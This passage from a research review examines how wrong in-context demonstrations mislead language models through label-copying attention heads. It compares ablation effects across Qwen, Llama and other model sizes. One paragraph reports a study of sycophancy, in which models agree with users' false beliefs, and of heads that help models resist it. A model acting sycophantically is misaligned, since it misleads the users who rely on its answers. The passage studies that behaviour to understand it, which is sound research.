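Jiao and colleagues also provide a causal comparison across model sizes. In their main task, a model has to work out from the demonstrations which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, so its prior knowledge doesn't help. One wrong demonstration among as many as eight lowered accuracy by 16 points on average over their two tasks. When the wrong demonstration turned a correct answer from Qwen3-4B into an incorrect one, the model had used that demonstration's operation 81% of the time.

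The researchers then switched off five, eight or ten of the heads that seemed most responsible, choosing them in two different ways. This helped the larger model less in both families. The best of the six combinations gave a relative improvement in accuracy of 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B but only 1.9% in Qwen3-4B, and 11.1% in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model but 4.6% in the 8-billion-parameter one. The difference may not be due only to ten heads being a smaller share of a larger model, because removing ten random heads did about the same damage at every size, between 4% and 5%.

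This could mean that larger models copy less or spread the copying over more heads. Work on sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, makes the second possibility plausible. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found heads that respond to false statements and help the model resist the user. Disabling them in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. At 70 billion parameters, disabling such heads had no clear effect, although other interventions showed that the signal they carry still mattered. The logit-lens sign of a late override also fell from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B. A pattern found in a small model may therefore be absent from a large one that makes the same mistake.

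The attention heads that matter for ordinary in-context learning also change with model size. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To identify function-vector heads, they gave the model prompts with shuffled labels and restored each head's average activity from correctly labelled prompts. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable. Across twelve models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with size. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads was no worse than removing random heads, provided that the main function-vector heads stayed in place.

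That result doesn't refute the copying explanation, because Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy with correct labels and identified induction heads by how they respond to repeated random text, not by whether they match inputs of the same class. But it does suggest another way random labels could do more harm to larger models. If these models rely more on a representation of the task that they build from the demonstrations, mismatched labels could damage that representation without any head copying a wrong label.

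Copying from the label position is still the best-supported explanation of how wrong labels change an answer. Removing a few of the attention heads that do this copying restores part of the lost accuracy, and the wrong answers tend to be the ones the demonstrations suggest. How this effect changes with capability is unknown. The experiments that intervene on wrong labels mostly cover models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none tracks the copying heads across a model family in which the accuracy lost to random labels falls and then rises.
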